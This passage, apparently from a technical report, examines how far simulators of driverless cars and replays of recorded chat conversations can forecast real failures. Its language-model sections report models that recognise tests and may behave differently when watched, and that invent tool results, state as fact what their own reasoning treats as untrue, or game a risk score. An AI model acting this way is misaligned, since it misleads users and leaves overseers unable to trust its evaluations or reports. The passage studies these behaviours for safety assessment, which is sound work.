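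NVIDIA's engineers compared four driving systems in 501 scenes and found that the systems ranked in the same order in OmniDreams as in a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. This is weaker evidence than agreement with road tests, and the order was not hard to reproduce because three of the four systems were the same model using four, two or one of its cameras. The comparison also counted collisions only while the car was within 4 metres of the recorded path, where reconstructed images are best and a generated world is least needed.

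A correct ranking can help a developer choose between versions, but it does not give the failure rate of any of them. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) reports tests of four versions of the control software for robots that open and close drawers. Trials in a generated world ranked the versions in the same order as separate physical trials, but the success rates differed. They were 13.9%, 55.6%, 58.3% and 69.4% in the generated trials, and 0%, 63.0%, 79.7% and 87.1% in the physical ones.

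For safety tests, a more worrying error is a simulator leaving out accidents. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two published world models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam videos of 100 real crashes. Each model was given the image from half a second before impact and the car's path, and generated what came next. Vista generated the collision in 9 cases and GEM in 12. In the others, the models often let the car drift from its given path or stop, or kept the gap between the vehicles constant. In one case, Vista made an approaching van vanish. Both models had learned from ordinary driving data, in which dangerous moments almost always end safely. A model that the researchers also trained on accident videos generated 86 of the 100 collisions. It wrongly added a collision to 8% of uneventful clips from the same accident collection, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM.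 On clips from an ordinary driving dataset, it did so no more than 1% of the time.

A car tested in a world like Vista's could make a mistake that would be fatal on a real road and not crash. The study did not test the companies' simulators, so its result does not carry over directly to them. Xiaomi's model had crashes in its training data. In NVIDIA's system, AlpaSim sets the vehicles' positions, so the car could still hit a van that had vanished from the images, although it would have had no chance to see the van. But the study does suggest a simple check that testers can run before relying on any world model, which is to start the model just before real crashes and count how many it reproduces.

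Even a world model that passed this check would not show how often its scenes occur on real roads. Developers deliberately train these models on a larger share of rare events than real driving contains, and XPeng's engineers say that the mix of scenes they selected for fine-tuning does not represent real frequencies. To estimate a collision rate, a tester has to get the frequency of the scene from another source. If the car hits a loose horse in 2 of 100 generated encounters, and accident or police records suggest one such encounter per 10 million miles, the estimated rate is 2 × 10^-9 collisions per mile. That estimate is very rough because it rests on only two collisions, and it also assumes that the generated horses look and move enough like real ones.

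## Checking whether the simulator can be believed

A tester who uses a simulator to estimate how often a car hits loose horses assumes that the simulated horses look and move like real ones. Simulator fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces real conditions and the system's real response to them. Low fidelity can lead to what Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call false confidence, when a simulator hides failures that happen on the road, and false alarms, when it produces failures that don't. Engineers waste time on false alarms, but false confidence can lead them to put an unsafe car on the road.

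### What to compare

Conditions must occur as often in the simulator as they do in use. To check this for a self-driving car, a tester can measure the gaps that simulated drivers leave when they cut in, and compare how often each gap size occurs in the simulator and in recordings of real traffic. The recordings must come from roads where the car will operate. The team must also not have used them to build the simulator, because a match would then show only that the team copied its data correctly.

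Simulated road users must react to the tested car as real people would. To check this, the tester needs recordings of a driverless car in traffic, including moments when it did something unusual, such as stopping for no visible reason. Recordings of ordinary traffic are not enough because they show how drivers react to each other. For each moment, the tester starts the simulator from the recorded positions, has the car repeat its recorded movements, and watches what the simulated drivers do. Each real driver reacted only once, so the comparison has to cover many moments. If the simulated drivers behind the car brake late in 20% of runs, the recordings should show about 20% of the real drivers braking late.

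The simulated sensor data must lead the car's software to the same conclusions as real data would. Lambertenghi and colleagues set a real camera image beside a simulated one and mark differences in the overall look, the vehicles, the road markings and the other road users. They add that testers must investigate separately whether any of these differences affects the car's driving. To do that, a tester can record a drive, rebuild it in the simulator, and give both sets of images to the software that detects objects. The results need comparing pedestrian by pedestrian. Suppose the software misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in the real images and 50 in the simulated ones. The miss rates match, but if the two sets of misses are unrelated, only two or three pedestrians will be in both, and testers can't use the simulator to find out which pedestrians the car will overlook.

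The car must also brake, steer and decide in the simulator as it would on the road. The tester stages the same scenario on a track and in the simulator, with the same starting positions and speeds, and compares the car's path, its braking and whether it hit anything. Both versions need several runs because a real car never does exactly the same thing twice, and Lambertenghi and colleagues note that some simulators also give different results from one run to the next.

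### How close the match has to be

Let x be the complete record of one hour of driving, including the weather, everyone's movements and what the car did. Write p(x) for the probability of that record in reality and q(x) for its probability in the simulator. The total variation distance between the two is

d = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

This is the largest amount by which reality and the simulator can differ in the probability of any event. A crash is one such event, so if θ is the probability of a crash in a real hour and θ_sim is the probability in a simulated one,

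|θ − θ_sim| ≤ d

The difference can be as large as d. Suppose a simulator is perfect except that it leaves out a condition that occurs in one hour in 10,000. Then d is 1 in 10,000. If the car always crashes in that condition and never otherwise, it will never crash in the simulator but will crash once every 10,000 hours on the road.

According to Sifakis, safety-critical systems must meet a failure rate of about 10^-8 per hour. If the simulated rate is 10^-9, the formula shows that the system meets this requirement only when d is at most 9 × 10^-9, and no dataset could demonstrate so close a match. By the rule of three, ruling out just one missing condition that occurs once in 10^8 hours would take 3 × 10^8 hours of recordings without it. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 34 years to record that much, and the same driving could test the system directly.

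Engineers can fairly reply that fidelity matters only where it changes the outcome. A simulator might get the colour of every parked car wrong, which would make d almost 1, and still give the right crash rate. The exact difference is

θ − θ_sim = Σ [p(x) − q(x)] f(x)

where f(x) is 1 if the hour contains a crash and 0 if it does not. The errors in colour cancel in this sum, provided that a parked car's colour never turns a safe hour into a crash. But colour did matter in the fatal crash with a white truck under a bright sky. Which details are harmless depends on the software under test, so someone has to check. For a failure the tester already knows about, this is easy: change the detail in the simulator and see whether the car still crashes. Nobody can do that for a failure they haven't found, or for a detail that the simulator lacks.

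The reply can still be made into something testable. Suppose the tester can show that, for a large set of hours, the simulator makes none of them more than r times too rare. Then

θ ≤ r θ_sim + (share of real hours outside the set) × (chance of a crash in such an hour)

With r = 3 and a simulated rate of 2 × 10^-9, the first term is 6 × 10^-9, so the second can be at most 4 × 10^-9 if the total is to stay within 10^-8. An assessor who knows nothing about the car's behaviour outside the set must assume that it crashes there, so hours outside the set can make up no more than 4 in a billion, and showing this from recordings is as infeasible as before. If a simple fallback prevents a crash in 999 of every 1,000 such hours, they can be as common as 4 in a million, and 750,000 hours of recordings could show that they are no more common than that. The same fleet of 1,000 cars would collect that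 many hours in a month.

So the reply holds if there is some reason, independent of the simulator, to think the car copes with whatever the simulator leaves out. This condition is demanding because "999 in 1,000" is hard to justify for situations nobody has listed, and the factor of 3 has to hold for rare events as well as on average. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce road testing and found none that could fully replace it for measuring the remaining risk.

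### Running the same test twice

A simulator can be right about one quantity and badly wrong about another in the same manoeuvre. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared 98 simulated runs with trials of a real vehicle that started in reverse at about 6 metres a second and then turned round. The rotation matched, but the simulator's peak sideways acceleration was between 3.5 and 11 times the real value, and its peak roll (how far the body leans) was only about a tenth of the real value. A tester who checked only the rotation would have approved the simulator, yet using it to judge whether the vehicle might tip over would have been a serious mistake, because it made the vehicle lean far too little. The real trials were also selected using the simulator, from a region it predicted to be safe, so they can't show how well it works near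 the limit.

Few studies compare a simulator with reality on more than one kind of measure. Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in driving tests. Of these, 94% reported some way of measuring the gap or validating a remedy, but only 61 studies, about a quarter, used measures from more than one of four families: what the sensors detect, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Even these 61 studies do not establish which discrepancies change a test's verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues also cite experiments in which failures found in simulation carried over only partly to a physical vehicle, and others in which different simulators gave conflicting results for the same driver-assistance system.

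High agreement on passes and failures can hide the same problem. Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios with both the real car and the simulated one. The real car fails five and the simulated car fails three, including two that the real car also failed. The verdicts agree in 96 scenarios, but the simulator missed three of the five real failures. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for the share of real failures it catches runs from about 5% to 85%. To show that it catches at least 95% of them, the tester would need 59 real failures, and the simulator would have to reproduce them all.

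Correlation is no safer as a measure. *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features*, a January 2026 paper, correlates physical and simulated tests of driver-assistance systems with the aim of approving them entirely in simulation. If a simulator always stops the car 2 metres too early, its stopping points correlate perfectly with the real ones, but a car that would stop a metre past a pedestrian on the track stops a metre short in the simulator and passes the test.

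Liu and colleagues describe Autoware's crashes on the test track as consistent with those in simulation, but give no measure of agreement. The track laps also couldn't show how other drivers react, because the only real vehicle was the one under test.

### A crash rate that matches

Liu and colleagues also checked their simulated traffic without Autoware in it. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 × 10^-6 crashes per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10^-6 in Michigan's records from 2016 to 2021, and Liu and colleagues take this as "confirming the fidelity" of the traffic. The types of crash and the kinds of road where they happened also resembled Ann Arbor's records. This is useful evidence, because Autoware's own crash rate would be hard to interpret if the simulated drivers around it crashed far more often than real ones.

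The 2% difference is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the team had tuned the drivers' errors to accident statistics, so some of the agreement was built in. There is also no obvious reason why the two rates should be equal, since the recorded rate covers a whole state, including its motorways and winter nights, while the simulated town has a speed limit of 30 miles an hour. Crash records miss many minor collisions, so a simulation that counted every contact should have produced a higher rate. Liu and colleagues had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights.

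A bigger limitation is that every vehicle in this comparison was a simulated human driver, so the result can't show how people respond to an automated car. Two simulators can give the same crash rate for human traffic but different rates for the automated car. Suppose that human drivers stop for no visible reason once in 100,000 miles, and that the driver behind hits them 1% of the time in simulator A and 5% of the time in simulator B. Such crashes then happen 10^-7 times per mile in A and 5 × 10^-7 times in B. B's makers can slightly lower its rate of other crashes so that both simulators give a total of 3.00 × 10^-6 crashes per mile. If an automated car stops needlessly once in 1,000 miles, drivers run into it 10^-5 times per mile in A and 5 × 10^-5 times in B. Both simulators match the human crash records, so those records can't be used to tell which is right about the automated car.

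Autoware did stop on a green light, so this case is plausible. Recordings that would help to settle it probably exist by now, because Liu and colleagues report that Waymo's robotaxis were serving the public in ten American cities by early 2026. An outside assessor would need access to the company's data. Liu and colleagues also name the behaviour of simulated people and the sensor data as the two main sources of the gap between simulation and reality.

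Autoware's crash rate was so high that such errors don't change the conclusion about its safety. For a car about as safe as a human driver, however, an error by a factor of two could reverse the conclusion.

### Rebuilding crashes and near misses

Real crashes provide tests that nobody would stage. A tester can rebuild one from video, vehicle data and police measurements, then replace one of the drivers with the software under test. This is a counterfactual simulation, which estimates what would have happened if one thing had been different. Before replacing a driver, the tester should run the reconstruction with the drivers' original actions and check that the crash happens. The two world models that left out most of the recorded dashcam crashes would fail this check.

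The result may depend on details that the records leave uncertain. A car travelling at speed v that starts braking after a delay t, and then slows at a constant rate a, stops within

v t + v² / (2a)

With a delay of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 20.7 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 24.3 metres from 55 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out 22 metres ahead, the software avoids the crash at 50 km/h but not at 55. When witnesses can only put the speed between 45 and 55 km/h, the tester should simulate speeds across the whole range and report the share of runs that end in a collision.

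Even a car with a perfect score on such crashes, which are the ones people had, could cause new ones by stopping at green lights. The simulation should also continue after the first impact. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged the person about 20 feet. Liu and colleagues mention the case, but their tests end at the first collision and would not reveal that type of failure.

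Counterfactual simulation can also partly recover what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken the wheel. The tester starts from the recorded moment of the takeover, lets the software keep driving, and simulates many possible reactions from the people nearby. If 120 of 1,000 simulations end in a collision, the takeover counts as 0.12 of a collision. Adding up these fractions for all takeovers gives the expected number of collisions without a safety driver. Suppose a fleet has 200 takeovers in a million miles. If the simulated people react quickly, the average takeover might count as 0.01 of a collision, for a total of 2 collisions. If they don't react at all, the average might be 0.05, for a total of 10. The tester should publish both totals, since the fivefold difference comes entirely from an assumption about how other people react.

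### What regulators require

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It has two versions under different treaties, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July, and it will become binding unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. If it does become binding, countries that objected need not apply it.

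Under the new rules, manufacturers must ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). Elliot London writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft required a manufacturer to state what its simulator is meant to cover, along with its limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. The manufacturer also had to estimate the numerical error and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The draft set no minimum fidelity but required quality in proportion to the risk. London works for rFpro, a company that sells simulators, and so has an interest in stressing how strict the rules are. But GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of amendments proposed that June, also lists a duty to document each simulator's scope and limitations.

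This lets an assessor reject, for example, a simulated result for wet roads at 80 km/h if the manufacturer has compared its simulator with reality only on dry roads at up to 50 km/h. But it doesn't specify how large a discrepancy between simulation and reality is acceptable, so two authorities could reach different decisions on the same file. London suggests that regulators avoided a threshold because a simulator's accuracy depends on how its users configure it, and says that an industry group is working on standard measures. Regulators are still working out the details too. Documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs include guidance from November 2026 on the evidence manufacturers should provide, and a European Commission paper from October on testing questions that the original rules left out or that need more work.

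### Signs of misplaced trust

An assessor can often recognise misplaced trust in a simulator without running it. One sign is a claim far more precise than the evidence for the simulator supports, such as a failure rate of 10^-8 per hour backed by 200 track runs. Another is uneven scrutiny. If engineers investigate every simulated crash and dismiss some as simulator faults, but accept every simulated pass, the remaining errors will mostly make the car look safer than it is.

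Another useful check is to change the simulator's assumptions and see how much the result changes. Suppose a company simulates pedestrians who always react in one second, and reports a crash rate to within 20%. If the rate triples when pedestrians take two seconds, the 20% describes only the sampling error, and the true uncertainty is much larger. A company doesn't know how uncertain its result is if it hasn't tried this, or if it has changed the car's cameras since it last compared the simulator with a real drive.

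The best evidence that a simulator can be believed is a set of forecasts the team wrote down before its road trials, including the wrong ones. A team that has run dozens of trials and can show only close matches between forecasts and results has probably adjusted the simulator after each trial.

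## Replaying recorded conversations to forecast a language model's behaviour

A recorded drive stops being a fair test once the tested car does something new, because the other vehicles in the recording can't react to it. Recorded conversations with a chat assistant have less of this problem, because a developer can take a conversation up to one of the user's messages, have a new model write the next reply, and stop before the user would have to react. The messages come from real people, so the developer doesn't have to guess what users ask or how often.

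### Why written test prompts are a poor guide to use

Developers usually test chat models on prompts that people or other models have written, and on real prompts that caused trouble before. Prompt writers have to think of the situations in advance. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) recommends testing many variations of each prompt, but accepts that developers cannot anticipate all the relevant ones before release. Choosing hard prompts is a good way to find failures but, like searching for car crashes, does not give a failure rate.

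Models can also often tell when they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model in each company's family did best. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual because someone is watching, or worse because nothing it does there has consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model remarked so often on being in a test that the results would have been unreliable.

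Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats recognition and behaviour change as separate questions. The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found a model's explicit remarks about being in a test had little effect on its behaviour. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which such reasoning could reduce a model's covert actions and removing it could increase them. An assessor can't know in advance which result will hold for a new model, so a test that looks like ordinary use is valuable either way.

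### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published the most detailed trial of replay in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They call the method deployment simulation. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.

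An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the team's list, and the team adds any the audit finds. For each item on the list, the team settles on a written instruction that tells another language model, the grader, what to count. The share of replies the grader flags is the forecast. After release, the team runs the grader with the same instructions on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

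Williams and colleagues tried this on four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 covered harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. For GPT-5.4, they replayed conversations recorded with GPT-5.2 and compared the forecasts with about 700,000 real conversations from the second and third weeks after release.

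The team publicly registered its first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts, but it did not look at the real rates until the following day. The final GPT-5.4 forecasts were therefore completed after the release but without knowledge of the real rates. The team analysed the earlier releases in retrospect.

The same grader produces both the forecast rate and the observed rate, so a close match does not show that either is correct. If the grader misses half of all harassment in both the replay and real use, the forecast will still look accurate. For deception, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, so it may miss cases where that reasoning doesn't reveal an intent to deceive.

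### How accurate the forecasts were

Before releasing a model, a developer will want to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared replays of each new model with replays of its predecessor, and checked whether real rates of harmful content moved in the same direction. They did the same with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously caused failures. Among rates that changed at least 1.5-fold, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). When smaller changes were included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

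Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where the prompts produced no failures from any model and so could not show a change. Without extremism, replay still leads, but only by 9 to 7 across ten cases.

Forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. Across 60 category-release pairs, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some categories are a hundred times more common than others, so any method that roughly identifies the common ones will get a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the real rates is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the old GPT-5.2 rates.

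Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had (p = 0.66). They were closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, replay was closer in 8 of 11 categories, and where it changed less, in 3 of 9. A few categories show how uneven the results were:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
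|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

False claims about tools tripled, which a developer needs to know about before release, and the forecast of this change was nearly perfect. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, and it implied a fall when the rate actually tripled.

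The success in categories whose rates changed is also less useful than it sounds, because nobody knows before release which categories those will be. A developer can see only where the forecast differs from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by at least 1.5-fold in eight categories. The real rate then moved in the forecast direction in five of them and in the opposite direction in three.

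In 6 of 9 categories, replay's forecasts were closer than the rate estimates the team derived from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047). The team corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, so it doesn't treat this result as confirmatory.

The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has had one known success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. If the audit reliably detects any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, this suggests that no new type of misbehaviour occurs more often than about once in 35,000. However, one success is weak evidence that the audit is that reliable.

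### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 also replay its own conversations. Write r(5.4→5.2) for GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rate when it answers GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) for its rate when it answers its own, and r(5.4) for its real rate. Then

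r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of the conversations, since the model and the replay conditions are the same in both rates. The second measures the effect of the replay environment, since the conversations come from the same source. If one ratio is too high and the other too low, they partly cancel.

Most of the large errors came from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the 21-fold error on calculator hacking must include an environment error of at least 21/2.5, or about eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the software generating the replies differed from the live product's software, and say they have since fixed this. If they are right, engineers can correct this source of error, although they can't control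 changes in what users ask from month to month.

This calculation needs conversations with the new model, so nobody can do it before release. But a developer can replay the old model on its own recorded conversations and compare the result with its known real rate. A large difference would suggest a problem with the environment, although this check would miss a fault that affects only the new model.

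The mix of conversations still matters. For a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, although some of the weekly variation may have come from changes OpenAI was making to the model's standing instructions at the time.

### Whether a model recognises a replay

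To see whether replay keeps a model from recognising that it is being tested, the team gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it to tell tests from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. From its reasoning, it appeared to rely largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer under a particular file name. In many of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

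On this measure and two others, which counted how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test or its overseers, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. Rates in traditional tests differed far more from the real ones. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, but in 1.2% to 26.8% of the samples from two groups of traditional tests.

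In this experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, whereas in a forecast the new model reads earlier replies by an older one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had six models judge one another's real conversations, and found that the identity of the model that wrote a conversation accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. The difference was clearest between models from different companies, so the effect is probably a bigger problem for someone replaying another company's logs than for a developer moving from one version to the next.

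### Simulating the tools an agent uses

Replay is harder for models that act on other systems. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over the internet hundreds of times in one session, and each result depends on the state of systems that have changed since the recording. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

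Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' outputs. They gave this simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. To measure realism, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

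The replays used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, all with the full state of the code available. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the original sessions. This is encouraging, but the same model served as both judge and tool simulator, so it may miss the same flaws in both roles. The record of the original session also helps less when the new model acts differently, although such models are the ones whose behaviour most needs forecasting.

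The digital bank Nubank uses simulation more modestly, to find faults in its customer-service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes tests in which tools that depend on stored data return made-up results in the correct format. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a wrongly configured server. Nubank then uses live trials to learn how customers fare, which seems sensible when the data behind the tools are invented.

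### Failures too rare to appear in a replay

Suppose that a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a replay of one million contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − 10^-7)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

so the replay will probably look clean. By the rule of three, a clean result supports only a ceiling of 3 per million, which is 30 times the true rate.

A replay usually records one reply per conversation, but a model generates text partly at random, so the same message can get a safe reply on one run and a harmful reply on another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

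Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced. For each test query they measure p, the probability that one reply shows the bad behaviour, and convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, they assume that among the riskiest queries ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

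ψ = −(ln n + b) / a

This means that −ln p, where p is the riskiest query's probability of producing a harmful reply, shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose p is 10^-8 for the riskiest query in a hundred and 10^-4 for the riskiest in a thousand. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10^-2 for the riskiest in 10,000 and 10^-1 for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of a thousand queries would almost certainly produce no harmful replies, but the probabilities measured in it would still lead to the forecast that some user will soon find a query that produces one a tenth of the time.

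Jones and colleagues used 900 queries, mostly about making dangerous substances, to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 34% of forecasts of the worst query were too low. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and always to more queries from the same source. Going from a million replayed conversations to 10 billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of 10,000.

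The method depends on the line staying straight and on the test containing the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how easily the second condition fails. In one experiment, 0.32% of prompts are an especially effective kind of attack. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the sample contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and fitting it more carefully will not help.

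They also tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of 5 to 246 at the deployment size where it was least accurate. These forecasts used only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used. With 5,000 prompts and other scores, such as the length of the reply, the average forecast was more often too high. An assessor therefore can't correct the method by adding a fixed safety margin.

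A good fit does not show that the line can be trusted, either. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) compared how toxic a model's worst replies were with and without a disturbance to its input. With 2,000 prompts, the fitted curves passed a standard statistical test, and the disturbance seemed to change the shape of the tail considerably. With 30,000 prompts, that difference shrank thirtyfold, to almost nothing.

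Importance sampling can measure small probabilities without extrapolating. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful replies more often, then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But each estimate applies to only one wording, and the risk can vary greatly between wordings. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for a model called Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 innocent rewordings. A replayed conversation contains only the wording its user chose. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on small models and single messages.

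Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst cases fall near the forecast line, instead of changing the forecast. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. They note, however, that a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply.

### What the recordings leave out

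Old conversations cannot show how people will use an ability that the old model lacked. If a new assistant can make payments but the old one could not, no recorded user has asked the old one to pay a bill and then argued about the amount. Weighting the recorded conversations differently cannot supply the missing ones, just as it could not supply the missing fog pictures. Williams and colleagues warn against relying on their results when a model gains substantially new abilities. Attackers will also try new tricks once they see how the new model responds. A company launching its first assistant has no conversations to replay.

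To protect privacy, OpenAI also used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying details. For the ChatGPT forecasts, it left out temporary chats and conversations from business customers and from software that connects to the model directly. It also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. People may well choose temporary chats for the subjects they least want stored, so the missing conversations could differ from the rest in the categories that matter, such as self-harm.

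Outsiders have no access even to the conversations that remain. Williams and colleagues therefore tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Researchers gathered it by offering free use of older ChatGPT models to people who agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues had three newer models answer 100,000 of these conversations. The rates they estimated from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

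This is enough for an outsider to notice a large problem, but not to check a company's stated rate. It may also make the method look more accurate than it is, because WildChat came from ChatGPT and the forecasts were about ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that the method works as well for other companies' assistants, or that a similar public collection would work for coding agents. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for deceptive behaviour was 3.1-fold instead of 2.5-fold, although that difference could be due to chance.

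An assessor who can't see the logs can still ask the developer for its registered forecasts and for the results of replaying the old model on its own conversations, since neither reveals any user's words.

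## Monitoring the system while it runs

Recorded conversations, simulators and test tracks are all attempts to test a system under its conditions of use before release. Where this is impossible, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest checking each real case as it arrives. These cases are representative by definition, but nobody knows the correct answers yet, so the check can't count errors directly. It has to detect something that tends to accompany them, such as an image unlike any in the training data.

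A runtime monitor checks the system during use and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback when the system violates a stated criterion. A fallback is a simpler or safer action, such as stopping a car or handing a case to a person. Engineers already use such monitors in aviation.

### Building the monitors

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues set out five steps and illustrate them with a design for software that helps doctors diagnose heart disease. The developers first write down the requirements, such as being right about as often as a trained clinician. They then list the inputs, outputs and results passed between models where something could break a requirement. Each data source needs its own check, because a normal-looking ultrasound image doesn't rule out a corrupted patient record.

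The third step is to choose a monitor for each of these points. In the heart example, one monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs, another for missing or invalid entries, and another for leading questions in the doctor's request. A database search checks the proposed treatment for risks and side effects. If the input checks fail, the doctor makes the diagnosis without the model. The fourth step is to test and tune the monitors. The fifth is to release the system and keep logs so developers can find the failures the monitors missed.

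The paper contains no new experiments, so it includes no test of the heart design. Its argument relies on earlier studies of individual monitors, which can't show how well several work together. For example, if six monitors each independently raised a false alarm for 1% of patients, about 6% of patients would trigger at least one.

### What each monitor can detect

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives three examples of why a European driverless car may misread a traffic sign. The sign may be Chinese, which puts it outside the car's operational design domain. It may be a rare European sign, which is inside the domain but may appear in too few training images. Or the model may have failed to learn a sign that the training data did contain.

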